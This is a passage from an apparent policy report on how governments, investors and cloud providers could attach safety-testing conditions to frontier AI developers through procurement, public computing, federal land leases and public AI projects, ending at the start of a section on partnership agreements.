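A small customer can influence a whole market if other customers adopt its standards. The best precedent is FedRAMP, the federal program that checks the security of cloud services. Since 2011, companies that want to store or process federal data in the cloud have generally needed its authorization. An independent assessor usually tests the service against a long list of security controls, and the provider must keep monitoring it afterwards. Agencies can reuse the results, so the provider doesn't have to start again with each one. Many state and local governments now use a program modeled on FedRAMP.

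Anthropic went through federal security reviews even though most of its sales were private. In June 2025, Claude received FedRAMP authorization at the highest level for unclassified work. The company also obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. A developer that accepts this much scrutiny to sell to the government might also accept an outside test for dangerous capabilities.

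The effect would be much larger if private customers asked for the same test. In the earlier example of a one-month release delay, Anthropic would comply only if it thought the chance of losing its public-sector income was above 27%. If banks, hospitals and other private customers that provided 10% of Anthropic's sales also refused to buy from a developer that skipped the test, about $8.6 billion a year would be at risk. A 1.6% chance of losing that income would then justify the delay.

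But private customers may not set the same conditions. A bank wants a secure cloud service because a breach could expose its own accounts. It gains much less from knowing that a model can't help a stranger make a biological weapon, since most of the victims would be other people. Private demand for that kind of test would probably depend on insurers, courts or regulators giving the bank a reason to care. Without that demand, the developer would weigh the cost of a delay against only its small federal sales.

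A developer can also make a separate product for the government. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude Gov, whose safeguards and usage terms differ from those of its commercial models. A condition on security or permitted uses could improve the government version without changing the public one. The effects of a requirement to test for dangerous capabilities would be harder to confine to the government version if both versions came from the same underlying model, because a dangerous ability in one would probably exist in the other.

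Someone also has to check that companies meet the standards. The Pentagon requires contractors that handle sensitive defense information to follow a federal cybersecurity standard. It had let many of them assess themselves and was moving toward requiring outside certification, but in July 2026 it suspended the next phase of that program. According to the Department of War (2026), its purchasing offices can still ask for self-assessments, and the security standard still applies. Many of these contractors depend on Pentagon work far more than any large frontier developer does.

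## Conditions on public computing, national laboratories and federal land

A frontier developer can do without federal customers, but it may still need other resources the government controls. Federal agencies own supercomputers, oversee laboratories whose staff design nuclear weapons, and hold large areas of land, some of it close to high-voltage power lines. The government could attach safety conditions to the use of any of these. How strict a set of conditions a developer would accept depends on whether it can find a substitute.

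### Public computing

In January 2024 the National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers and teachers free access to computing, data and AI models. A federal task force had proposed spending $2.6 billion on the NAIRR over six years. The pilot instead relied on machines that agencies already had and on gifts from companies, such as $20 million of cloud credits from Microsoft.

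The Energy Department has much bigger computers at its national laboratories, but private clusters have outgrown them.

| Computer | Who runs it | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Oak Ridge National Laboratory | About 38,000 |
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | About 44,500 |
| Aurora | Argonne National Laboratory | About 64,000 |
| Colossus, March 2025 | xAI | 200,000 |
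| Project Rainier, October 2025 | Amazon, for Anthropic | Nearly 500,000 |

Chip counts are only a rough guide, because some chips do several times as much work as others. The private figures are also more than a year old, and companies have kept building. Power use is another measure. El Capitan draws about 30 megawatts, while the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) describes a private data center campus planned for federal land in Kentucky that would have 1.8 gigawatts, 60 times as much.

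The government is getting some of its newer supercomputers by sharing them with the companies that supply them. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced two such machines for Oak Ridge with the chipmaker AMD. The department hosts them, companies provide the hardware and capital, and both sides use the computing. Because the government needs private capital for these machines, it isn't in a strong position to ration computing to the industry.

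The terms of use mostly concern who can use the machines and what happens to the results. The NAIRR pilot is for people at American institutions, and a small company can apply if it has a federal grant. Scientists compete for time on the Energy Department's open machines by writing proposals. They pay nothing if they publish their results, while a company that wants to keep its results secret pays the full cost. However, the NAIRR task force recommended vetting proposed research for its effects on privacy and civil rights. Reviewers could similarly check whether a model might help someone make a pathogen.

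Suppose the National Science Foundation went further and, like the NIH Guidelines, required anyone who accepted public computing to get an outside test of every model they released, wherever they trained it. A university laboratory that needs 50,000 chip-hours might pay $150,000 for them commercially, at $3 an hour. Many laboratories couldn't afford that, so they would accept the test. A cluster of 500,000 chips provides 50,000 chip-hours in six minutes, so its owner would never apply for public computing and the rule wouldn't affect them.

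Small companies fall in between. A startup might be unable to train its first model without free computing, so it would probably agree to the test. If the model did well, the startup would attract investors, rent its own computing and leave the program, so the condition would stop applying at about the time the company started building models that mattered more.

The rule might even do some harm, because many academics use public computing to study weaknesses in AI systems. They would have to pay for tests or wait for them, while the companies whose models they study would be unaffected.

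Conditions on public computing make more sense for AI models of biology, which need far less computing power. In 2025 researchers trained Evo 2, a model that can write DNA sequences, on about 2,000 chips, which is within reach of a public program. They left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data to make misuse harder. The July 2026 policy on dangerous research doesn't ban purely computational work, so a NAIRR rule requiring the same exclusion would cover work that the biosafety conditions don't.

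### Tests that need classified knowledge

An AI company needs people with security clearances to properly check whether its chatbot would help someone build a nuclear weapon. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about weapon design is secret even if a private company produces it, and only people with a clearance may handle it. Without them, the company can't tell an answer that would help build a weapon from one that is alarming but wrong.

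The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude for nuclear risk in 2024. NNSA and Anthropic later built a classifier, a program that sorts nuclear questions into worrying and harmless ones. NNSA supplied a list of warning signs that it could share without revealing secrets, and Anthropic used the list to write artificial conversations for testing. The classifier sorted about 96% of them correctly. OpenAI has worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory on testing for biological risks. In January 2025 it agreed to put one of its models on a Los Alamos supercomputer for nuclear weapons scientists to use.

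Classified testing does very well on one of the six properties of an effective funding condition, because a developer has no other supplier. It does badly on dependence, because a developer that dislikes a laboratory's terms can release the model without the test unless some other rule requires testing. Refusing to test would also be a poor sanction for NNSA to threaten, since the public would lose more from an untested model than the developer would.

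That would change if a law, an insurer or a large group of customers required the test. A developer would then need the laboratory's cooperation to sell its model, and NNSA could ask for better security or earlier access in return. The pressure would come from whoever imposed the requirement, but such a requirement is possible only because the government has people who can do the testing.

### The Genesis Mission

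In November 2025 the White House announced the Genesis Mission, which the Energy Department leads. It aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). The mission had 297 projects in its first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

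AI companies provide some of the support for this public program. In October 2026, 11 companies committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits to the mission's consortium, a body for cooperation between government and industry, as Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. The other eight, including Anthropic and Google, pledged the remaining $700 million. The total is equivalent to nearly half of the mission's $5 billion.

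The Energy Department can't threaten to stop paying companies that are giving it something. It could refuse the gift, but its own scientists would lose the tools. OpenAI could withdraw $200 million of support without much trouble, since it earned that much in less than two days in the third quarter. A laboratory that had built two years of experiments around OpenAI's models would find the break much harder. If the laboratory also tested those models for dangerous abilities, it would have a reason to avoid annoying the company.

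The Energy Department has increased this dependence through its own grants. Wilkinson reports that large teams applying for money from a $293 million program had to have a private partner. A university group could therefore need a company's agreement to compete for public money. Darío Gil, who heads the mission, has rejected reports that his office is diverting other research funds to it. If those reports were right, more scientists would need a company partner to keep their funding.

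The Energy Department could still use the grants to impose conditions on companies, because more companies than universities or laboratories took part in the first 278 team awards. In principle, it could require every company that received money to have all its models tested. But if those awards shared the $293 million, they averaged about $1 million each, and a frontier developer would turn down that amount rather than accept a costly rule.

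The donations suggest that companies want something from the mission, perhaps future customers, feedback from expert scientists or goodwill in Washington. If $200 million of credits costs OpenAI, say, $80 million to provide, then taking part is presumably worth at least that much to the company, and it might accept a $10 million safety test to stay in. However, a company that mainly wants goodwill could get it in other ways, and the credits would cost it very little if they used computers that would otherwise sit idle.

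### Executive Order 14141

The United States has come closest to copying the biosafety condition for AI by offering companies federal land for data centers. President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. It directed the defense and energy secretaries to look for at least three sites each where companies could build data centers capable of training frontier models. Companies would compete for the sites, and the winners could own what they built there.

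Section 4(h) set out terms for the leases:

- The companies would pay all the costs, including environmental reviews, new power lines, the eventual removal of the data center and a market rent.
- They would follow federal standards for protecting the site and everything on it from theft and sabotage, including model weights.
- Companies that owned or operated a frontier data center would sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department. It would provide for joint research and evaluations to assess the national security risks and other significant risks of the models.
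- They would report who had invested in the project or in the models running there, and limit the role of investors whom the secretaries considered a security risk.
- They would help the government regularly assess the models developed there, and offer it access to them for national security work on terms at least as good as the market's.
- They would obtain enough new clean power to match the data center's electricity use hour by hour.

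The remaining terms dealt with construction deadlines, American-made chips, further clean energy options and spare computing for small firms.

The security and evaluation terms covered any model that a company developed, acquired, modified, ran or stored at the site, or in the course of work there (the security standards said "used" instead of "run"). If a developer had trained a model on private land in Texas and then copied it to a federal site to answer customers' questions, the government could have evaluated it because it ran on federal land. The order wouldn't have covered a second model that the developer kept in Texas. A rule with the institution-wide reach of the NIH Guidelines would have covered both models.

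The difference might have been small in practice, because a developer usually runs its main product in many data centers, and keeping it off a large new site would have defeated much of the purpose of leasing the site. But the developer could easily have kept an experimental model elsewhere, and experimental models can be the most dangerous.

The evaluation agreement was also mild. A company had to cooperate, but section 4(h) did not require its models to pass a test or require it to delay a release. The secretaries could leave out a term if they thought it conflicted with their legal powers or the national interest. The order was firmer about protecting the computers themselves, and called for regulations, with penalties, within a year.

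As with federal loans for data centers, the terms might also have bound the wrong company. The order let one company own a data center and another run it, and either could rent computing to a third. That customer could have rented elsewhere if it objected to the government's terms.

The promise to offer models for national security work might have caused trouble later, because a lease gives the government leverage that whoever is in office can use for any purpose. In 2026 the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on military use. If Anthropic had been running models on a federal site by then, the Pentagon could have argued that the lease obliged the company to cooperate, though the order also called for "appropriate safeguards."

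President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, in a new order that also promised loans and other help for data centers. The Energy Department didn't ask for bids until September, so it seems no company had to decide whether to accept the revoked order's terms to get the land.

### The later solicitations

The Energy Department identified 16 possible sites in April 2025 and picked four of them in July. *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* reported "enormous interest" from industry. The department then asked for proposals at each site separately.

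| Site | Land | Some of the terms | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho National Laboratory | About 100,000 acres | Rent mainly in cash, no department funding | The department expected to choose partners in December 2025 |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | About 245 acres | Majority American ownership, reviews for foreign influence, a bond to pay for removing the buildings | Proposals were due on December 1, 2025 |
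| Savannah River, South Carolina | 3,103 acres | Private partners build and operate the project | NNSA chose Amentum, an engineering contractor, to negotiate a lease |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Part of a site of roughly 3,550 acres | The developers supply more power capacity than the campus needs | The department chose Brookfield, an investment firm, to develop and run the campus |

Like the Biden order, these solicitations made companies pay the costs. At Idaho, applicants had to pay for everything from design to demolition, according to *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025). They could offer computing to the Energy Department as part of a deal, but didn't have to. The first operating lease would last at least ten years.

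The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) contains the terms for Oak Ridge. Its general lease requirements cover insurance, fences, soil erosion and access for officials, but not tests of AI models. They ban activities that endanger the health and safety of the workforce or the community. This ban could arguably apply to a dangerous model, but it more naturally covers fires and chemical leaks.

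The review for foreign influence is much stricter. The Energy Department can examine a company before choosing it and keep monitoring it for the life of the lease. The company must report a change such as a new foreign owner within 15 business days. If the department finds a risk, it can require changes, such as removing a person or firm from the project, and it can end the lease if those changes aren't enough. The company can't appeal. A safety term in the lease could use the same procedure when a model fails a test or the company refuses one.

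The Energy Department probably has more freedom to add such a term to a lease than to a purchase. Federal purchasing rules favor customary commercial terms, but the department says these rules don't govern the Oak Ridge request because it is offering land, not buying anything. It also reserves the right to impose any requirement a lease needs to comply with its policies. If it adopted a policy on testing frontier models, it could add it to future leases without a new law.

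The government would have less freedom to make the offer more attractive. The law restricts some federal energy loans for projects that already benefit from other federal support, and cheap land can count as support. A company that got a rent discount in return for safety testing might therefore find it harder to get one of these loans.

By July 2026 the department had announced its selections for two of the four sites, Savannah River and Paducah. Amentum's project at Savannah River would have a 1-gigawatt data center and about 2 gigawatts of generation, starting with natural gas and moving to nuclear power. But NNSA (2026) cautioned that choosing the company for negotiations "does not constitute a final lease award." The Paducah announcement named the partners and put the private investment at more than $100 billion, but didn't mention a signed lease. State regulators still had to approve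 that project's power agreement. In March the department had also announced a similar project at Portsmouth, Ohio, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). It is unclear whether anyone has signed a lease at Idaho or Oak Ridge.

Neither chosen company is a frontier developer. Amentum's digital infrastructure partner, DC BLOX, isn't one either, according to the description in World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). A safety term in these leases would have to bind the companies' tenants. At Oak Ridge, a company needs the department's written approval to sublet, so officials could refuse a tenant that wouldn't accept model testing. But a developer that rents computing by the hour may not count as a tenant. The Biden order handled this better because its terms applied to any model that ran at the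 site.

### Is federal land worth the conditions?

Electricity provides the best evidence that companies will accept public conditions in return for federal land. At Paducah, the developers plan 2 gigawatts of gas generation and large batteries for a 1.8-gigawatt campus, so that they can send spare power to the region. If gas plants cost $2 million per megawatt, the extra 200 megawatts cost $400 million, 40 times the cost of the $10 million model test in the Anthropic example. That figure somewhat overstates the developers' concession, because they can sell the spare power and would want some of it as a reserve anyway.

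Federal land can also help a developer get around local opponents. Officials are using it partly for that purpose, according to a press report summarized in SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026). City zoning rules don't apply to the Oak Ridge site, although the Energy Department promises to coordinate with local governments. The Paducah site also has power lines, water and fiber connections from its years as a uranium enrichment plant.

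But some federal sites offer developers little more than land. At its Idaho site, the Energy Department won't let developers use its power network, water rights or fiber connections, according to Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*. Developers have to secure their own, as they would on private land.

Leasing federal land can add an environmental review that a private site might avoid, because the lease is a federal action and the department has to meet the review requirements before construction starts. The department has said it will use exemptions liberally to keep the reviews short. Some sites also have old contamination. At Oak Ridge, companies can't use the groundwater, and in one area they need approval to dig.

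Developers also have many alternatives to federal land, and the industry is building most of its data centers elsewhere. Construction at Paducah should finish in 2031. If the project's $100 billion is spread over five years, it comes to $20 billion a year, less than 3% of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend in 2026.

The conditions a developer would accept on federal land depend mainly on how much time the land saves. Suppose a federal site lets a developer open a data center six months earlier than the best private site, and the data center earns $3 billion a year in profit. The head start is worth $1.5 billion. A yearly model test costing $10 million would cost $100 million over a ten-year lease, so the developer would agree to it. A condition that delayed one release a year by a month, at $675 million per delay, would cost $6.75 billion over the same period, so the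 developer would build on private land. If a private site were available just as quickly, the developer might choose it just to avoid the test.

A company that builds a data center on federal land can't move it, which in theory gives the government a lot of leverage. Even a 0.1% chance of losing a $100 billion campus is an expected loss of $100 million, far more than the cost of a $10 million test. But officials would hesitate to close a site that employs hundreds of people and supplies power to the region, so they could more credibly threaten to raise the rent for any data center that runs an untested model.

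## Publicly run frontier AI projects

A government could own or direct a public frontier project, alone or with other governments, instead of attaching conditions to land or computing. Merely holding shares in a developer or testing companies' models doesn't count as a public project.

Proposals for public AI projects take four forms:

- A single national project: one government pays for the work and makes the decisions, as the United States did when it built the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project.
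- An international laboratory: several governments share the cost and control of one research center. The usual model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which European countries founded because accelerators were becoming too expensive to build alone.
- A public-private partnership: governments and companies share the cost, and companies do much of the work. The F-35 fighter program works this way.
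- A smaller public model: a university or agency trains a model for research, public services or local languages without trying to match the best private ones. This isn't a public frontier project, although governments often promote both as ways to rely less on foreign companies.

### How a public project could create leverage

A government that owned the leading model could delay its release without threatening anyone's funding. NIH has this kind of control over its own laboratories. In April 2025 it halted all experiments at its high-containment laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, over safety concerns, whereas its dispute with EcoHealth Alliance, a grantee, took years. But if private developers had equally capable models, delaying the public one would not delay theirs.

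A public project could also show that safer practice is workable. If a public laboratory tested every model for two months before release and still kept up with private developers, companies would find it harder to call such testing impractical, and courts and insurers might start to treat it as reasonable care. But the demonstration wouldn't make testing cheaper for companies. A company that expects to lose $675 million from a one-month delay, as in the Anthropic example, could point out that a public laboratory doesn't lose sales when it delays a release.

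Private developers might also come to depend on the project for data, talent or chips. A government could, for example, let developers train on anonymized medical records only if they accepted outside testing. Talent would be harder to withhold, because researchers can resign and join a company. Chips offer the most leverage, because every frontier developer needs advanced chips and very few companies can make them.

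### Belfield's allied partnership

The Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership built around chips and led by the United States. It would include allies such as Britain, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and companies such as Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. He thinks the comparison with CERN is misleading because frontier AI has military uses, so including a rival such as China would carry too great a risk of espionage. He prefers a comparison with the F-35 program, in which allies get different levels of access depending on what they contribute.

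The partnership would develop in five phases:

1. The governments agree on a pilot project and promise to buy the next generation of AI chips, since other customers will already have ordered the current one.
2. The partnership builds a cluster, probably in the United States, and trains a frontier model. It assesses the risks beforehand and tests the model during and after training.
3. If the pilot succeeds, the members decide whether to pay for another cluster and model, and repeat that decision every year or two.
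4. Chipmakers sell their most advanced chips first, or even exclusively, to the partnership for a set period. Private developers and national projects join it.
5. The partnership shares some information with rival countries, such as edited test results, to reassure them that it isn't preparing a surprise attack.

The fourth phase would create the leverage. Belfield doesn't propose banning private frontier training. A developer that stayed outside could train smaller models, build on the partnership's models, or wait to buy its used chips. Licensed companies and agencies could also run copies of the partnership's models, with monitoring to stop them from passing the models on or making them dangerous.

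Suppose each new generation of chips does twice as much computing per dollar, and the partnership gets all the new chips for the first year. An outside developer that spends $10 billion on computing that year would need to spend $20 billion to get what $10 billion would buy on the new chips. Joining would therefore be worth up to $10 billion to it, about 15 times the cost of the one-month release delay, so a developer that cared only about money would accept the delay.

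The threat of withholding chips is much stronger than any condition on federal land or contracts, because a developer can't easily find other chips. It is also easier to carry out than closing a data center, since chipmakers could leave a developer out of the next shipment while it kept the chips it already had.

But the governments would first need some way to direct chip sales. Outbidding private buyers would be very expensive, given how much the largest technology companies plan to spend. The governments could instead use the law to give the partnership priority. A government with that legal power could deny chips to any developer that avoided safety testing, even if the government built no model of its own. Belfield proposes this too, as part of a separate plan for domestic regulation.

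He compares the partnership with a private project and a national one on seven qualities. He ranks the partnership first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and resisting misuse, second to the national project on security, and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgments, and he presents them as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

Belfield is candid about the drawbacks:

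- Equal votes could cause deadlock or let allies outvote the United States, so he expects Washington to make the decisions and consult the others. It might not want to share the benefits at all.
- More members would mean more opportunities for spies. He recalls Klaus Fuchs, the German-born British physicist who passed Manhattan Project secrets to the Soviet Union.
- Strict security could mean intrusive vetting and windowless offices, which would slow research and drive staff away. Secrecy could also suppress useful disagreement.
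- Replacing perhaps four frontier projects with one would concentrate power, add bureaucracy and leave less room for different approaches.
- Countries that couldn't buy the chips might feel threatened.

The plan also assumes that better models will keep needing much more computing. If developers found a way to train them with much less, or across many small sites, control of the newest chips would matter less. Bringing private developers into one project would also be harder now than when Belfield wrote in 2024 and put the cost of a frontier training run at $10 million to $100 million. It would mean reworking very large computing contracts, including Anthropic's commitments of about $900 billion.

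### What governments were building in late 2026

No government had built a model that matched the best private ones. The main programs differ in how close they hope to get.

| Program | Aims at the frontier? | Conditions on private partners |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI gigafactories | Yes, by supplying computing for frontier training | Rules on European sovereignty, and a general aim of meeting EU safety standards |
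| European Future AI Initiative | Yes, partly through new kinds of model | Unclear |
| Switzerland's Apertus | No | Almost none, since anyone can download the model |
| British public computing | No | Mainly rules on who can use the machines |
| South Korea's model competition | Nearly, with a target of 95% of leading models' performance | Mainly performance and originality |
| India's AI mission | No | Mainly local development and Indian languages |

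The gigafactories are the largest of these. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called the plan "akin to a CERN for AI" when she announced it in February 2025 (EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 200m AI investment plan at Paris Action Summit*). But companies will lead the gigafactories, whereas CERN's member governments own and run it together. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), the EU's supercomputing body and participating governments will buy computing time from the gigafactories for researchers, companies and public agencies to use.

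The EU plans to support up to seven AI gigafactories. Four would have at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three would have at least 100,000 each, for a total of at least 600,000 (Open Future, 2026, *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories*). The EU is offering €10 billion in public money and hopes to attract another €20 billion from private investors (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). The chips would still be American (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*), and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure them (*EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*). The United States could therefore interrupt a project meant to reduce Europe's dependence on it.

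The EU's call for tenders to create AI gigafactories gives much less attention to safety than to sovereignty. The *CfT AIGF Tender Specifications V1* (2026) devote a section to European digital sovereignty. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* reports that the Commission wants the technology to meet EU standards "on data protection, safety, security, and ethics," which is a broad aim. A specific condition might require an operator to refuse any customer that trains a frontier model without outside testing. The EU would have leverage to ask for this, because public money could cover a third of the investment and an operator might struggle to replace it. A large American developer could still rent computing power elsewhere.

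The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is closer to an international laboratory. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the Commission on December 2, 2026, to combine public computing with private investment (Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026)). It should start work on frontier models in the second quarter of 2027, with initial funding of over €1 billion, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Private partners have promised €800 million of support over five years (Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026)). They therefore seem to provide most of the funding, which would make it harder for governments to impose terms on them.

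EFAI's public computing is small by frontier standards. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French news report, puts it at 100 million chip-hours a year. That equals about 11,400 chips running all year, or roughly 2% of the number Amazon was running for Anthropic at Project Rainier in October 2025. EFAI plans to study new designs, such as models of the physical world, which may let it do more with less computing if the research succeeds. *Frontier AI initiative*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, supports this approach, arguing that a public-private nonprofit can focus on risky research with high potential rewards. It also warns that frontier training from 2027 will require a budget in the billions.

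Other European programs have different aims. Nineteen EU countries plan to direct more than €10 billion into industrial AI (Krempl 2026, *Europe's billion-euro offensive*). RAISE, a €107 million network of researchers, promotes the use of AI in science (CADE, *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research*).

Switzerland's Apertus model shows what a modest public budget can achieve. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing center released it in September 2025, along with its training data and methods. The larger version has 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token, so the total was about 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. That is less than a third of Belfield's figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. Training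 Apertus took about 6 million chip-hours, which would cost $18 million at $3 per chip-hour.

The Apertus team left out data from websites that had opted out of AI training, which shows that developers can respect such requests and still build a useful model. But the team gave up its leverage by publishing the model, because it can't withhold a model that anyone can copy.

Britain has concentrated on computing and testing. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol has about 5,400 AI chips, and the government plans to expand public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. The Sovereign AI Unit, with up to £500 million, supports British companies. The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models but doesn't build them.

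South Korea has come closest to attaching conditions to public computing, as funders do to research grants. In August 2025 it chose five teams, most of them led by large companies, to compete for government chips, data and help with recruitment, and planned to eliminate teams in stages. In January 2026 it dropped Naver Cloud, part of one of the country's biggest internet companies, for using a component of a Chinese model when the rules required original work. The government could enforce a safety test in the same way, although a company as large as Naver can carry on without government chips.

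Programs like India's and Singapore's depend on frontier developers more than the reverse. India's AI mission has a budget of about $1.2 billion and gives developers cheap access to chips. In 2025 it selected the startup Sarvam AI to build a model for Indian languages and offered it 4,096 chips for six months. Singapore funds SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, and has built some versions on open models from Google and the Chinese company Alibaba.

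### The cost of reaching the frontier

The gigafactory plan provides a rough price for a frontier-scale project. If 600,000 chips cost €30 billion, including buildings and equipment, the project costs €50,000 per chip. At that rate, a cluster of one million chips, about twice the size of Project Rainier in October 2025, would cost €50 billion ($57 billion). Belfield estimated that a cluster of about that size would cost $10 billion to $100 billion.

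| Money | Amount | Share of a €50 billion cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Firm EU commitment to the gigafactories | About €1 billion | 2% |
| The same, with the expected match from member states | About €2 billion | 4% |
| EFAI's initial funding, public and private | Over €1 billion | Just over 2% |
| All the public money offered for the gigafactories | €10 billion | 20% |
| The gigafactories' full public and private budget | €30 billion | 60% |

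Most of the €10 billion is not yet certain. Open Future describes only about €1 billion as a firm EU commitment, with the rest of the EU's share depending on its next long-term budget. Even the full €30 billion would pay for computing in at least seven countries rather than one large cluster, and private investors would want to rent much of it to customers.

The €50 billion also does not cover salaries, electricity or the next cluster. Belfield expected the next generation of clusters to cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion. A project that bought only one cluster would soon fall behind and lose most of its influence over private developers.

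The United States could afford such a project. The cluster would cost a little more than NIH's yearly budget, but much less than the $400 billion that Belfield gives as the initial development cost of the F-35. He doubts that Washington would borrow on a wartime scale for AI, because investors are already willing to pay for it. Their willingness is a good reason to share the cost with companies, but the government can dictate less as companies contribute more.

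### Nationalization and public shareholdings

A government could take over an existing developer instead of building a project from scratch. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that it is too dangerous to leave to "oligarchs." Thierer (2026) takes the opposite view in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*. He sees these demands as part of an old pattern, in which people respond to every major new technology by calling for central control in the name of safety, jobs or sharing wealth.

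Belfield considers nationalization very unlikely. Buying the AI companies at market prices would cost trillions of dollars. OpenAI and Anthropic alone were worth about $2.75 trillion at their November 2026 valuations, or 57 times NIH's yearly budget. Seizing them without full payment would provoke strong legal and political opposition, and the federal government has little recent experience running large companies. It would also need the cooperation of researchers who could quit.

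President Trump has suggested the smaller step of having the government own part of the AI companies on the public's behalf. OpenAI discussed giving the government a 5% stake, according to Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). The stake would have been worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), asked how the public would receive the money and who would bear the loss if AI shares fell. He also described the plan as the president demanding a cut in return for not attacking the companies.

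Like the government's 10% stake in Intel, a 5% stake in OpenAI would give the government little control without special rights. It would also make costly safety measures less attractive to the government. At OpenAI's later valuation of $1.25 trillion, the stake would be worth $62.5 billion, and a 10% fall in the share price would cost the public $6.25 billion.

### Objections and replies

Public projects can be slow. The EU announced its gigafactories in February 2025 and opened the bidding in July 2026. Applications were due on November 12, but the organizers extended the deadline a week beforehand, and the call now lists deadlines of December 3, 2026 and February 4, 2027 (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)). If the EU still picks the winners in early 2027 and they take the full 18 months to start operating, the gigafactories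 will open in the second half of 2028. That would be too late by the estimate of an EU envoy, who said in November 2026 that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China (Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026)).

A project can start sooner by using existing computers, as EFAI seems to be doing, or by hiring companies that build data centers quickly. But existing public computers are too small to train a leading model, and relying on companies for speed gives them more bargaining power.

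Other critics worry about concentrated power, since a government with the only frontier model could use it to watch its citizens or weaken its opponents. Belfield replies that only a few companies can work at the frontier already, and that courts, legislatures and allies could restrain a joint project. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic strengthens the critics' objection. Anthropic could refuse to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons because it was a separate company. Staff at a national project could object or resign, but they would have no contract terms to restrain the government. An allied partnership would be somewhat safer because its members could withdraw, but Washington could continue without them if it controlled the cluster.

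A public project might also speed up the international race. If the United States put its best researchers and chips into a government program, China might assume a military purpose and respond with a larger program. Belfield thinks involving allies would make a secret attack harder to plan, and that a joint project could let rivals verify some of its work. This might make China less worried about a surprise attack, but probably not about being excluded from the newest chips.

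Finally, the government would be judging its own work. A project director who had spent €50 billion would be under pressure to release a model, and the officials deciding whether it was safe might report to the same minister as the director. NIH has a similar conflict because it conducts research in its own laboratories and also oversees research elsewhere. Its oversight role hasn't prevented mistakes in those laboratories. When NIH searched them in 2014, it found forgotten samples of ricin and dangerous bacteria that staff had stored improperly.

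Governments can reduce this conflict. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it in 1974 and gave regulation to a separate body. The CDC helps enforce the select agent rules and runs laboratories that must follow them, so the Department of Agriculture inspects those laboratories. A public AI project could likewise submit its models to a testing agency with its own budget and the power to block a release. The testers would need access to the project's secrets, and a government that considered a model vital to national security might be reluctant to let them block its release.

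## Safety terms set by investors and cloud providers

Investors or large cloud providers could withhold support from a frontier AI developer that skips a safety test, as NIH does with universities. They have five main tools for this.

| Tool | How it could serve safety | What companies are known to use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Investment terms | The developer owes a penalty if it releases an untested model | Shares of profit and revenue |
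| Board seats | Directors vote against a risky release | Information and influence over strategy |
| Staged payments | The investor pays each installment after an outside test | Business milestones, corporate restructuring |
| Cloud contracts and acceptable use rules | The provider suspends a customer that runs an untested model | Minimum spending, bans on illegal or abusive use |
| Control of computing | The provider refuses to supply a training run, or takes chips back | Keeping capacity for the provider's own needs |

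No major investor or cloud provider is publicly known to have made its funding or computing power conditional on safety testing. Most of the contracts are confidential, so one of them might include such a condition.

### What the partnership agreements contain

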